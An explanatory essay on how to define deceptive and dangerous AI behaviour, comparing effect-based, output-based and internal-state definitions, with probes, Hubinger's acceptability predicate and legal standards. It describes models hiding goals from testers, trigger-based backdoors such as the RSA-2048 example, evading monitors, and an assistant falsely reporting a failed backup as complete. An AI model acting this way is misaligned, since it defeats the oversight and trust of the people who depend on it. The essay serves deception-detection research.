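# Defining dangerous AI behaviour by a model's internal states

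## Three ways to define dangerous AI behaviour

AI developers test their systems for dangerous behaviour before release and watch for it afterwards, and some laws now require them to report it. All of this requires a definition of which behaviour counts as dangerous. Much of the debate concerns deception by large language models, the systems behind chatbots, which write text and increasingly also run programs and edit files for users. Deception gets this attention because it can make tests for other dangerous behaviour unreliable. *The Promise of White-Box Tools for Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (FAR.AI's deception team, 2026) argues that without a reliable way to detect deception, nobody can trust a safety test to reveal how a model is disposed to act.

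Three kinds of definition are in use. An effect-based definition classes behaviour as dangerous by what it does to the world or to people's beliefs. An output-based definition uses what the model says or does, regardless of cause or result. An internal definition uses the states or processes that produce the behaviour, for example whether the model asserted something that it internally represents as false. *Truthful AI* (Evans, Cotton-Barratt and colleagues, 2021), an early proposal for rules on AI speech, makes much the same distinctions between the damage a statement causes, whether the statement is true, and whether the speaker believes it. Each requires a different check.

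### The backup example

Suppose a company's AI assistant manages the nightly backup of the company's files. One morning an employee asks how it went, and the assistant replies, "The backup completed." In all four cases below, the company has no usable copy of its files, but how the assistant came to write that sentence differs.

- **Case A.** The assistant read a log that recorded a success. The log was wrong, and the backup had failed.
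- **Case B.** The assistant read in the log that the backup had failed, and reported completion anyway.
- **Case C.** The backup program did run to the end, so the sentence is true. But the copied files are corrupt, and the assistant, having found this out, worded its report to hide it.
- **Case D.** The backup failed, and the assistant never looked at a log. Its developer had trained it to give this reply to every query, so a question about the weather would have produced the same sentence.

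The simplest effect-based test is whether the report left the employee with a false belief about the files. It did in all four cases, and the damage is also the same. The employee sees no need for a second backup, and the company discovers the problem when it tries to restore its data.

Published definitions of this kind are usually narrower. Park, Goldstein and colleagues (2023), in *AI Deception*, define deception as the systematic inducement of false beliefs in pursuit of some outcome other than the truth, and they say that an AI system need not have beliefs or goals to meet this definition. Case A does not qualify because a single mistake caused by one faulty log is not systematic. Case D still qualifies because it is a regular pattern that training produced without regard to accuracy. A later survey with the same main title, *AI Deception* (2025), also sets intentions aside, but it requires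 the receiver to form a false belief and act on it in a way that benefits the AI system. Definitions can also use effects other than false beliefs. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) defines catastrophic risk largely by casualties and money, with a threshold of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than one billion dollars of property damage, in a single incident involving certain kinds of conduct by the model.

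An output-based definition does not depend on the employee's beliefs. Evans and colleagues call a system truthful if everything it states is true. A checker compares the sentence with the state of the files and finds the sentence false in cases A, B and D. Since nobody always knows what is true, they propose a more practical standard of avoiding "negligent falsehoods", meaning statements that are unacceptably likely to be false where an AI system could feasibly have recognised this. This standard depends on the information available to the system, but not on why it made the statement. It excuses the assistant in case A, where all the available information indicated success, but not in case D, where the assistant could have read the log.

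Case C passes either version. Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Hallucination to Scheming*, call this pragmatic distortion, meaning technically true statements that mislead through framing, selective emphasis or what a listener will naturally infer. Philosophers call such a statement a palter. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the example of Mary, whose boyfriend asks whether she has seen her former boyfriend Valentino this week. She answers that Valentino has had mononucleosis for two weeks. This is true, but she had a date with Valentino the night before. An output-based definition could cover misleading wording as well as falsehood, but the checker would then have to judge what a listener is likely to conclude.

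Internal definitions come from the traditional account of lying. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, a lie is a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person so that they will believe it. Whether the statement is actually false does not matter. In a story by Jean-Paul Sartre, a prisoner under interrogation names a place where he believes his comrade is not hiding. He has lied, even though the comrade happens to have gone there.

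*Telling FIBS* (Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues, 2026) defines a knowing falsehood as a reply that contains at least one statement the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive. Belief is hard to establish in a machine, and the paper accepts several kinds of evidence for it, including clear evidence in the model's context, such as the result of a tool it has just run. The failure log in case B is evidence of this kind, so the transcript alone is enough to label the report. The definition excludes misleading but true statements, and therefore case C.

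Other internal definitions still require intention. In *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, a Google DeepMind paper, Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) focus on strategic deception, a systematic attempt to cause a false belief in someone to bring about some outcome. Case C fits if hiding the corruption served some purpose. Case B fits only if the assistant wrote the falsehood to mislead the employee for some end, which the case description does not specify. Case D does not fit. Smith and colleagues would call it conditioned deception, a trained response to a cue that takes no account of what the listener will believe. They compare such behaviour to an opossum playing dead.

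*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (Shkolnikov, 2026) illustrates the same point with a thought experiment about a system controlled by two coin flips. One decides whether the system trades on insider information, and the other decides whether it admits this to the user. A quarter of the time the system trades and doesn't admit it, but nothing in the system selected that silence for its effect on anyone.

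Scheming is narrower than any of these. A model schemes when it has misaligned goals, which its developers did not intend, and hides them from developers or evaluators as part of a plan to pursue them. None of the four cases includes enough detail about the assistant's goals to count as scheming.

The table applies the simplest version of the effect-based and output-based definitions, and two internal ones.

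| Case | Effect-based: does the employee end up with a false belief? | Output-based: is the statement false? | Internal: is it a knowing falsehood? | Internal: is it strategic deception? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: wrong log | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| B: read of the failure | Yes | Yes | Yes | Only if it was meant to mislead for some end |
| C: true but worded to hide | Yes | No | No | Yes, if the hiding served an end |
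| D: same reply to everything | Yes | Yes | No | No |

Small changes to these cases can change how the definitions classify them. On a night when the backup succeeds, the assistant in case D makes a true and harmless report, so it passes the effect-based and output-based tests although the model is the same. If the log in case B were mistaken and the backup had worked, the assistant's statement would be true and would mislead nobody about the files. It would still be a knowing falsehood, because Hollinsworth and colleagues, like the traditional account of lying, allow that such a statement may happen to be true. If the assistant in case D were shown the failure log, its reply would become a knowing falsehood under their rule about evidence in the text, even though it would have written the same reply whatever the log contained.

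Many working definitions combine these kinds. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) identifies two elements of deception, a false belief in someone else and an intention or goal in the deceiver, so the everyday concept includes both an effect and an internal state. In the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, Anthropic tells Claude to sincerely assert only what it believes to be true and never to try to create false impressions, including through technically true statements. That wording covers both case B and case C, and it is entirely internal because it depends on what Claude believes and tries to do.

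Legislators have also mixed them. The EU's AI Act, as quoted in the European Commission's *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, prohibits AI systems that use deceptive techniques "with the objective, or the effect" of materially distorting people's behaviour, but only if significant harm follows or is reasonably likely. California's law also requires developers to report a model that uses "deceptive techniques" against them to subvert their controls or monitoring, even if there are no casualties. This applies outside tests designed to elicit such behaviour, and only if the episode demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. The California Legislature did not define "deceptive techniques", so it is unclear from the text whether a reflex like the one in case D would qualify.

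### Generality and checkability

Generality and checkability both matter when an evaluator chooses among these definitions. Generality is how well a definition covers dangerous strategies that nobody anticipated, and checkability is how reliably an evaluator can tell whether a given case falls under it.

A rule that is easy to apply may not cover every dangerous behaviour, and vice versa. For example, a rule could say that the assistant must never report a completed backup when the log records a failure. Anyone with the log and the report can apply this rule in seconds, but it misses case C and would miss an assistant that edited the log first. A rule that the assistant must never leave the company worse off covers all of these cases and anything else the assistant might come up with, but nobody could apply it on the morning of the report.

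Evaluators want generality because they cannot list what a more capable system might do. A system that is better than any human at hacking or persuasion may find strategies no tester would think to include. The FAR.AI team point out that high confidence from testing would require checking every high-risk situation in which the model might operate, which evaluators cannot do.

The FAR.AI team want a definition that evaluators can check early, because some harms cannot be undone by the time anyone observes them. The company in the example can at least start making proper backups the next day. The team are considering a worse case, in which a model acquires goals its developers did not intend, passes its safety tests by deceiving the testers, and then takes harmful actions once in use, such as corrupting the data that will train its successors. A definition that evaluators can apply only after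 the damage cannot help them decide whether to release the model.

A definition based on an internal state, such as representing a statement as false while asserting it, could cover both the backup report and strategies nobody has yet imagined, if that state were present in all of them. It could also be applied reliably if instruments could read the state accurately. It would have neither advantage if much dangerous conduct involved no such state and nobody could establish what a model believes.

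### Reading a model's internals

A language model is a neural network. It splits a text into short pieces, represents each piece as a long list of numbers, and passes these lists through a stack of layers that recompute them. The numbers it computes along the way are its activations. They depend on everything the model has read so far, so the assistants in cases A and B have different activations even though they write identical sentences, because they read different logs.

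A probe is a small classifier that researchers train to read a property from a model's activations. They collect transcripts labelled, for example, "knowing falsehood" or "honest", record the model's activations on each, and adjust the probe until its scores separate the two groups. The trained probe can then score new transcripts, often between 0 and 1. The simplest probes compute this score from a weighted sum of the activations.

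Probes are white-box methods, which use a model's internals, while black-box methods use only its inputs and outputs. A typical black-box monitor is a second language model that reads the transcript and rates how suspicious it looks. Some monitors also read the chain of thought, the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. These monitors are still black-box, because the reasoning is text the model produced.

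How an evaluator checks for a behaviour is separate from how the behaviour is defined. An internal definition picks out knowing falsehoods, but an evaluator could look for them using only black-box methods, such as asking the assistant afterwards whether it had answered truthfully.

To test any such method, researchers need cases where they already know the answer. One source is model organisms, which are models they deliberately train to have a known flaw. The FAR.AI team trained one that always uses the word "incidentally" when it answers physics questions and denies having any such aim unless the questioner gives a password. A test of lie detection needs a model that believes the opposite of what it says, which is a demanding condition. Cooney, Africa and Irving (2026), in *Did you lie?*, therefore built 13 model organisms and looked in the chain of thought for confirmation that each held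 the opposite belief.

Researchers usually report a detector's performance as an AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the detector scores a random positive case above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1. Some papers write the AUROC as a percentage.

Suppose a probe scores seven backup reports. The three knowing falsehoods score 0.9, 0.7 and 0.4, and the four honest reports score 0.6, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1. Pairing each falsehood with each honest report gives twelve pairs. The falsehood scores higher in every pair except 0.4 against 0.6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

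This figure describes how well the probe ranks cases. Using the probe as an alarm also requires a threshold. At a threshold of 0.65, the probe catches two of the three falsehoods and flags no honest reports. Lowering the threshold to 0.35 catches all three but also flags one honest report in four.

The frequency of falsehoods also matters, but it doesn't affect the AUROC. If 100 of 100,000 reports are knowing falsehoods, an alarm that catches 90 per cent of them and goes off for 1 per cent of the honest reports will catch 90 falsehoods and raise 999 false alarms. Only about one alarm in twelve will be real.

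## Why define danger by what happens inside the model

If evaluators could list everything dangerous a model might do, and could undo any harm that slipped through, they would have little need for internal definitions. The argument for such definitions starts from the view that they can do neither. It has five premises:

1. Nobody can list a capable model's dangerous strategies in advance.
2. Some harmful effects become visible only when it is too late to undo them.
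3. A careful deceiver and an honest model can behave identically in tests.
4. Dangerous strategies that rely on concealment share some internal property.
5. Evaluators can read that property.

Definitions of danger based on a model's outputs or their effects can miss harmful strategies that nobody thought to list. The effects may also appear late, and a dangerous model can produce the same test results as a safe one. Definitions based on internal states do better only if concealed strategies share an internal property that evaluators can detect.

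### Conceptual and empirical premises

Whether anyone can list a model's strategies in advance is an empirical question, but there is a conceptual reason to doubt that testers could list plans that only a more capable system would find. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher whose early work contains much of this argument, notes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that developers also cannot reproduce every future situation in training, because they cannot predict the future in complete detail.

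The premise about late effects is also empirical, and it is true of only some harms. One reply is that developers could keep training a model after release and correct each fault as it appears. Hubinger answers that a deployed model will still face situations in which a bad action is irreversible, and a later correction does not help with those.

Hubinger shows with a simple calculation that even a model with no plan to deceive can pass a long test and fail later. Suppose the model has the same chance p of behaving acceptably on each occasion, in training and in use, and that every value of p is equally likely at the outset. If the first m occasions are all acceptable, the chance of at least one failure in the next n is n/(m + n + 1). After a million acceptable occasions in training, the chance of a failure is about 50 per cent over the next million uses and about 91 per cent over the next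 ten million. The test record is reassuring only if training occasions far outnumber later uses, which Hubinger considers hard to arrange.

That calculation assumes that the model behaves the same way in training and in use. A deceptive model would look for a difference between them. Hubinger gives an example from Paul Christiano, another safety researcher. RSA-2048, a very large number from a former public factoring challenge, is the product of two primes. A model could misbehave only when it sees those primes, which it can check with one multiplication. Testers cannot trigger this behaviour without first finding the primes, which nobody had done when Hubinger wrote. The date is a simpler trigger, since a model could behave well until its training data is safely in the past.

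Two models can, in principle, match on every test anyone runs and differ elsewhere. Whether ordinary training produces such models is an empirical question. Thormann's *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes* quotes the researcher Adam Jermyn, who argued in 2022 that above some level of deceptive skill, evaluators should stop trusting behavioural experiments whatever they show, because a deceptive model could have produced the same results.

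The premise that concealed strategies share an internal property rests partly on a conceptual argument. Someone who hides a plan from a particular person needs some grasp of what that person knows and expects. Thormann argues similarly that if a machine adjusts its behaviour to each situation to mislead whoever is listening, information about that situation has to pass through its internal states on the way to its output. Whether different strategies use states similar enough for one instrument to detect them all is an empirical question. The premise covers only strategies that rely on concealment, and some dangerous conduct may involve no deceptive thought.

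Whether evaluators can read the property is mainly an empirical question, and experiments with probes can help answer it. *A Problem to Solve Before Building a Deception Detector* raises a conceptual difficulty as well. Even researchers who understood a model's algorithms far better would still need to explain how those algorithms relate to a state such as intending to deceive.

### Hubinger's acceptability predicate

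Hubinger started from Christiano's notion of acceptability, a standard for behaviour that has to meet two conditions. First, developers can be content with a model that always behaves acceptably and also earns a high reward on average. Second, requiring acceptable behaviour must not make a hard training problem much harder. Acceptability is a minimum standard and doesn't measure how useful a model is. A model that makes an honest mistake or fails to do anything interesting is still behaving acceptably.

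Christiano suggested enforcing it through adversarial training. A second system, the adversary, searches for inputs on which the model behaves unacceptably, and the training process penalises the model for that behaviour. A trigger like the factors of RSA-2048 defeats this method, because the adversary cannot produce the input. Christiano therefore proposed letting the adversary describe the input instead, for example as any text that contains those factors. Nobody can run a model on a description, so whoever oversees the training has to work out what the model would do from its internals. Hubinger concludes in *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* that transparency is the core problem, because the scheme mostly works with good enough tools for looking inside the model and has little chance without them.

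In later work, from around 2020, Hubinger asked what an overseer should look for once it can see inside. He separates three statements, each of which can be true or false of a given model:

- **S:** the model is safe, in the narrow sense that it avoids a particular catastrophic fault such as deceiving its developers.
- **A:** the model has some chosen property, the acceptability predicate, which should guarantee S.
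- **O:** the overseer judges that the model has this property.

Hubinger imposes two conditions. First, every model with the property must be safe, so A implies S. Second, if a model is safe and the overseer judges that it has the property, it must actually have it, so S and O together imply A. These conditions exclude three of the eight possible combinations of A, S and O.

| Safe (S)? | Has the property (A)? | Overseer judges that it does (O)? | What this amounts to |
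|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | A safe model that passes |
| Yes | Yes | No | A safe model that the overseer wrongly fails |
| Yes | No | No | A safe model that fails because it lacks the property |
| No | No | No | A dangerous model that the overseer catches |
| No | No | Yes | A dangerous model that fools the overseer |
| Yes | No | Yes | Excluded: the overseer is checking for something else |
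| No | Yes | Yes | Excluded: the property does not guarantee safety |
| No | Yes | No | Excluded for the same reason |

Hubinger deliberately leaves open the possibility of a dangerous model that fools the overseer, because he does not want to rely on an overseer that no model could trick. The training process therefore has to avoid ever producing a dangerous model that can do so. Training changes a model in many small steps, and Hubinger wants safe models that fail the overseer's check to form a buffer between the safe models that pass and the dangerous ones. A model that drifts towards danger will then fail the check while it is still safe, and further training can push it back. Training must also start from a model that is not dangerous.

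Hubinger advises against checking a model's internals for deception itself, because by the time such a check finds something, the model has a reason to hide it. Training that penalises whatever the overseer detects may then teach the model to hide better, and from the outside this would look as if the problem had been solved. Early successes could also mislead developers, because checks that catch clumsy deceivers would miss a model competent enough to conceal its deception from the moment it begins. A clean result shows only that the model is not deceptive yet. Rice's theorem, a result in computer science, also implies that no procedure can decide for every possible program whether it will behave deceptively.

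Hubinger proposes checking for a precursor, an earlier and simpler property that a model must lose before it can become deceptive. His usual example is myopia, which means caring only about the present step. A model that hides its goals during training behaves well now to gain freedom later. A myopic model has no reason to do this. If an overseer notices that a model has started to care about later steps, the developers can intervene before it has anything to hide.

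One drawback of a precursor check is that it rules out models that plan ahead, which plenty of safe and useful models may need to do. A wide buffer gives better protection but excludes more of these models, so Hubinger adds the requirement that the best model to pass should perform nearly as well as the best safe model of any kind. Myopia also protects only against deception that benefits the model later. A myopic assistant could still falsely report that a backup was complete if the reassuring answer benefited it immediately. Late detection is also not certain to fail, because an overseer trained directly to spot deception might become very good at it, at least against a model that is not much smarter than the overseer.

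### Defining deception by its effects

In *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, the philosopher Christian Tarsney (2024) rejects the idea that a definition should refer to a model's states. He writes that a system that can persuade voters to support an authoritarian politician, or its operators to connect it to other computers, is dangerous "regardless of what's going on inside its head". He also expects philosophers to keep disagreeing for some time about whether AI systems have beliefs and intentions.

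On his definition, a statement is deceptive with respect to a question if it tends to move the person who receives it further from the belief she would endorse under semi-ideal conditions. Conditions are semi-ideal when she has been shown all the available relevant information and has had enough time to think about it. Information is available if humanity as a whole has access to it, for example on the public internet. The definition doesn't assume that she reasons well. A statement is manipulative if it tends to move her choices further from those she would endorse under the same conditions.

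Suppose a buyer thinks there is a 40 per cent chance that a car is the safest in its class. With all the public information and time to reflect, she would say 30 per cent. An advertisement mentions a safety award the car won but leaves out a rival's award from a more credible organisation, and her estimate rises to 70 per cent. Everything in the advertisement is true, but it is deceptive because it has moved her from 10 points away from her informed estimate to 40 points away. A statement that moves someone in the right direction can also be deceptive, if it overshoots so far that they end up further from their informed estimate than they started.

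To avoid paternalism, Tarsney compares people's beliefs with their own considered views rather than with the truth. If the standard were accurate belief, a system could hide evidence about a vaccine's side effects to convince people, correctly, that vaccines are generally safe, and this would not count as deception. Under his standard it does count if people would reject the resulting belief on informed reflection. His standard also covers unintended harm, which definitions that require an intention to trick have trouble covering. *Ethics of generative AI and manipulation* (2025) argues that manipulation that emerges from an AI system without anyone intending it may be a much greater threat than people using such systems to manipulate others.

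In principle, an evaluator can apply the definition by experiment, comparing what people believe beforehand, what they believe after reading the model's output, and what they endorse in conditions as close to semi-ideal as possible. Tarsney admits this is unrealistic at scale, because testing one model would take thousands of hours of human work and developers can produce new variants cheaply. He therefore proposes separate AI systems that flag misleading statements and add context, along with rules requiring disclosure of the model, the prompt and the unedited output behind AI-generated content.

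Taken literally, the definition can miss the case that most worries advocates of internal definitions. Suppose a model has a hidden goal and assures its developers that it has none. If no public record reveals the goal, the developers might well believe the assurance even under semi-ideal conditions, so the assurance would not have moved them away from what they would believe under those conditions. The definition does cover this case if available information includes whatever an inspection of the model would reveal, but then nobody can apply the definition here without inspecting the model.

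Tarsney is less opposed to looking inside models than his definition suggests. He grants that, under a particular theory of intention, whether a system has intentions is an empirical question, and that the answer may help to predict risk. For example, a system that intends to deceive might mislead people in a wider range of circumstances. He also wants his monitoring systems to have full information about the systems they watch. He therefore disagrees with Hubinger much more about what makes behaviour deceptive than about what counts as evidence.

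Leonard Dung (2025), in *A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models*, still defines deception partly by a system's goals, but requires little for a system to have one. A system is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because those false beliefs serve its goals. A system has a goal in this sense if describing it as having one helps to explain or predict its behaviour. The goal need not be an internal state that directly controls the system's actions.

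Systems that meet this minimal condition can differ greatly, and Dung describes each with five dimensions: skillfulness, learning, deceptive inclination, explicitness and situational awareness. Skillfulness is how likely the system is to succeed when it deceives. Situational awareness is how much information it has about its circumstances, and explicitness concerns whether it has explicit internal representations. A system's deception profile consists of its scores on all five. A chatbot that flatters everyone might score high on inclination and low on the other four, while a system that rarely deceives but knows when it is being tested would have a quite different and more worrying profile. Dung holds that researchers can study all five dimensions empirically. Internal facts are therefore one measurement among several, taken after researchers have used the minimal condition to decide whether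 the system can deceive.

### Measuring false beliefs in dialogue

Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue from Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, turned an effect-based definition into a number. Their measure, belief misalignment, tracks how far a conversation moves a listener from the truth about a set of facts. Each fact is worth 1 if true and 0 if false, and the listener's belief in it lies between 0 and 1. The measure adds up the gaps between belief and truth at the end, subtracts the same sum from the start, and divides by the number of messages the speaker sent:

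belief misalignment = (total gap at the end − total gap at the start) / number of messages

A seller is describing a house with a bad roof and a large garden. The buyer starts with a belief of 0.5 that the roof is sound and 0.5 that the garden is large, so the total gap between her beliefs and the truth is 1. If the seller sends a message that raises the buyer's belief in a sound roof to 0.9, the total gap becomes 1.4 and the score is 0.4. But if the seller also truthfully praises the garden in that message, raising the buyer's belief in a large garden to 0.9, the total gap is 0.9 + 0.1 = 1 and the score is 0. The honest remark cancels out the lie in the score, although the buyer may care far more about the roof.

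Abdulhai and colleagues had language models talk to each other in four settings: a seller and a house buyer, a nutritionist and a patient, a charity worker and a possible donor, and two parties dividing a set of items. The listener was not told to be suspicious. A separate language model estimated the listener's beliefs from the dialogue, and twenty people rated 60 of the dialogues for deceptiveness. Belief misalignment correlated with their ratings at 0.788. The next best measure, how much the listener's beliefs changed in any direction, reached 0.738, and counting false statements reached 0.609. In these dialogues at least, the effect on the listener's beliefs matched people's idea of deception better than the number of false statements did.

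The eight models in the study deceived in about 26 per cent of their turns without being instructed to. The effect of instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests and behave as people prefer, depended on the task. On a scale from 0 to 1, the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3.1 scored 0.20 on the housing task before this training and 0.67 after it. The 8-billion-parameter version fell from 0.44 to 0.13 on the nutrition task. Effect-based and output-based studies continue with newer models. In *What Game-Theoretic Benchmarks Miss*, Shi, Zhang and colleagues placed agents running on GPT-5.4 in a resource-gathering simulation whose prompts mentioned neither deception nor strategy. Agents with fully aligned goals deceived in 28.65 per cent of their messages, compared with 21.65 per cent for agents with competing goals.

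A measure of this kind can also serve as a training signal. Abdulhai and colleagues used it to train the smaller Llama model on the housing task. The trained model scored 0.11, which was 77.6 per cent lower than the standard instruction-tuned version's 0.49, but its task reward also fell, from 0.53 to 0.40. Both the training and the scoring required the researchers to know the facts about each house. Evaluators who worry about a hidden goal do not know the relevant fact, so they have nothing to compare the listener's beliefs with.

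### The legal case for objective standards

Many laws make liability depend on what a person knew or intended. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that such laws could let AI systems and the companies behind them escape responsibility, because current systems don't have intentions the way humans do. Courts already have two ways to handle cases where they cannot tell what someone intended. They can ascribe an intention, for example by treating people as intending consequences they knew were practically certain, or they can ignore the actual intention and ask whether the conduct was reasonable. Ayres and Balkin would apply both approaches to AI and hold the people who design and use it liable.

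They also argue that the best reason for the law to look into a person's mind is to protect liberty. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation has to prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. Holding speakers liable without that proof would frighten people out of contributing to public debate. An AI program has no such liberty to protect, and fear of a lawsuit does not silence it. Even if a future model had intentions, it would not follow that it deserved the protection people get from a test of their state of mind.

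Ayres and Balkin's main example is a chatbot that invents a list of crimes when asked what crimes someone has committed. They think it makes no sense to ask whether the chatbot acted with malice. They would treat it as a defectively designed product and ask whether the designers took reasonable care in choosing training data, filtering outputs, testing the system and warning users. A company should not owe a lower duty of care because it replaced a human agent with a machine.

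Dangerous strategies are hard to list in advance, and this matters in court too. Negligence usually requires that the harm was foreseeable, so a developer could argue that an AI agent caused an injury in a way nobody had thought of. *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable* argues that accepting this defence whenever the exact causal path was new would misplace responsibility. Some legal scholars would give intention a larger role. Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, cite experimental evidence that AI agents persist in goals and form strategies, and propose factors for deciding when the law should treat AI conduct as intentional for a particular purpose. They do not think this requires legal personhood.

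Objective standards work well for deciding who pays after an accident. They are less helpful to an evaluator deciding whether to release a model, because "reasonable care" includes thorough testing and someone still has to decide what to test for. If a deceptive model could pass every behavioural test, reasonable care might come to include examining its internals, even under a standard that doesn't depend on what the model intended.

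### Thormann's objections

Thormann thinks that definitions that don't refer to internal states cannot capture strategic deception, the kind he considers most dangerous. He objects to the definitions of Tarsney and Dung mainly because they fail to separate deception from error. His own definition relies on generalised versions of belief and desire that are less demanding than the human ones.

He gives the example of a woman who believes on a Monday that it is Tuesday, because her phone shows the wrong date. When a friend mocks her for getting the day wrong, she shows him the phone and he believes her. She has moved him away from what he would believe with all the relevant information, and his false belief serves her goal of not being mocked. Her behaviour meets both definitions, even though she only made a mistake.

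Thormann then describes a language model that picked up from internet forums the false claim that a seahorse emoji exists. Suppose the model internally represents this claim as true, just as it does the claim that Paris is the capital of France. When a user asks, it confirms that the emoji exists and links to one of the forum posts. The user now has a false belief, and if the model has the goal of pleasing users, convincing them with a source serves that goal. But the model's answer matches what it represents as true.

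A defender of effect-based definitions can accept the result and still argue that the user is wrong about the emoji either way, and that a standard meant to protect users should cover careless errors as well as lies. *AI Deception*, a survey by Park and colleagues, is similarly broad. It discusses strategic deception alongside flattery, the imitation of common mistakes and misleading explanations, which it notes are more complex cases, and it recommends strict regulatory scrutiny for systems capable of any of these. Thormann acknowledges that neither Tarsney nor Dung set out to define strategic deception. Tarsney defines deceptive statements, and Dung defines a minimal capability. Dung also agrees that when a system has beliefs, they matter more to deception than whether a falsehood served a goal.

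This reply is convincing for consumer protection, but less so for deciding what to do about a model. Tarsney himself observes that as models become more capable, false statements from hallucination should become rarer, while deception should become more serious. A developer who finds that a model has misled its users therefore needs to know whether the cause was hallucination or deception, and cannot learn this from a definition that treats them the same.

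Another reply is that behaviour can distinguish the two. If someone corrects the woman's phone, she will stop saying that it is Tuesday, whereas a liar might carry on. *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games* (Ward, Toni and Belardinelli, 2023) defines belief and intention by how an agent acts, and *Tall Tales at Different Scales* proposes behavioural notions of belief for language models. In the second paper, models whose evaluator made systematic mistakes learned to say what the evaluator would accept, even when they believed something else according to the behavioural test. *A diagnostic hierarchy of epistemic betrayal in large language models* (Danielle Ryder, 2026) avoids mental states but requires that the system had a more transparent alternative when it selected the misleading output. This requirement might excuse the model in the emoji example if it had no access to better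 information.

These behavioural tests work on models that do not anticipate them. A careful deceiver could respond to a correction just as an honest but mistaken model would, by apologising and changing its answer. Evaluators can therefore use behaviour to distinguish error from deception in many ordinary cases, but not when a model is skilled enough to imitate error, which is when they most need to tell the two apart.

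Thormann also objects that the behavioural definitions cover reflexes, such as flattery that a model learned because users reward it, while researchers on strategic deception usually exclude them. He thinks the difference matters for risk because a system that represents what its listener believes can adapt its deception to that listener, while a reflex produces much the same falsehood for everyone. He agrees with Tarsney that a persuasive system is dangerous whatever happens inside it, but claims that his narrower definition gives fewer false alarms when the aim is to find such systems. Dung can answer that skillfulness and situational awareness already capture the difference between reflexes and adaptive deception, as a matter of degree. Fewer false alarms may also mean more missed dangers, because a crude reflex in a system with hundreds of millions of users can mislead more people than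 adaptive deception in a system with only a few users.

The last objection is practical. Researchers who study a model's activations can't tell what to look for from a definition based only on effects. With Thormann's definition, they can check whether the model represents how its answer will affect the listener's beliefs, and whether disrupting that representation makes the model worse at deceiving. Tarsney could reply that we can define what counts as deception without specifying how to find it, just as a doctor can define a fever by temperature and still look for an infection.

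## What it takes for a model to believe something

Internal definitions of lying all depend on what the model believes, and philosophers have no agreed account of belief, even for humans. In case B of the backup example, most people would say that the assistant believed the backup had failed, because it had just read this in the log. But they might disagree about whether this is true because of something in the assistant's activations or because of how it behaves. The answer affects whether a probe could find a belief at all.

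### Two accounts of belief

Representationalists hold that a belief is an internal state with a belief-like role. For example, someone who believes that it is raining has a state in her head that tends to arise when it rains and leads her to take an umbrella. On this account, a probe can find a model's belief if it detects a state with the right role. A model without such a state doesn't have the belief, even if its answers seem knowledgeable.

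Interpretationists hold that a system believes something if attributing that belief, together with suitable goals and some degree of rationality, best explains the evidence about the system. Suppose an AI assistant reports that a backup is complete and then quietly starts it again. Restarting the backup makes sense if the assistant believes the first attempt failed. An interpretationist can attribute this belief without knowing anything about the assistant's activations, and might still attribute it even if no probe detected it.

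Interpretationists differ over which evidence counts when deciding what a system believes. David Chalmers (2025), in *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, distinguishes three versions of the view. Donald Davidson allowed only behaviour, while David Lewis allowed every physical fact and imagined working out a man's beliefs and desires from complete knowledge of him as a physical system. Chalmers adds a version for computers, based on computational facts. For a neural network, these include its activations, inputs and outputs, history, and weights (the numbers set during training). The interpreter may also need facts about the system's surroundings. In this version, an interpreter weighs a probe's reading as evidence alongside the model's behaviour.

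Chalmers would like researchers to build a "thought logging" system that records a model's beliefs, goals and other attitudes over time. Logging active concepts would not be enough, because a model in which "kill" and "humans" are both active could be representing "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Even a whole sentence could be a goal, a prediction or a supposition. Current probes are far from providing such a log. Researchers usually train a separate probe for each proposition, which requires knowing when that proposition is true, and they have no obvious way to extend the method to goals. Chalmers also warns that a sophisticated system could find many ways to evade a thought log.

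Smith and colleagues prefer a behavioural definition of belief from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. A system has a belief to the extent that people can predict its behaviour by treating it as an agent with that belief. An explicit internal representation might be enough for a belief, but it isn't necessary. They point out that an agent's beliefs, desires and actions are related, so someone who knows two of the three can often work out the third. This works fairly well for animals, whose basic drives are familiar. A dog wants food, so its actions reveal where it believes the food is. With a language model, researchers are unsure of both the goals and the beliefs. In an ordinary conversation, the model also does nothing but make statements, so researchers have no separate action to compare with its words. An assistant that can also take actions, such as rerunning a backup, provides better evidence.

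Even good evidence may not settle exactly what an agent believes. Smith and colleagues give the example of someone who arrives at the office without his keycard and says he left it at home. He might believe that it is on the bed, in a coat pocket or just somewhere in the house, and there may be no deeper fact about which of these he believes.

A purely behavioural account is awkward for evaluators worried about careful deceivers, because testers may never create the situation in which such a model would reveal its deception. The talk abstract *Is AI Deception Real?* takes the middle position that people attribute mental content mainly on the basis of behaviour, and can refine the attribution by intervening on a brain or on a model's activations. Chalmers's computational version allows the same combination of evidence.

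### Four criteria for a belief-like signal

Some researchers doubt that language models have beliefs, because the models only predict the next piece of text. Murray Shanahan compares a model to Wikipedia, which contains the fact that Burundi is south of Rwanda but does not literally know it. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, reply that we can't infer how a system works from what it was trained to achieve. Evolution favoured humans who left descendants, and humans came to track the truth in some areas as a by-product. A model might likewise track what is true because this helps it predict text, but whether any model does so is an empirical question.

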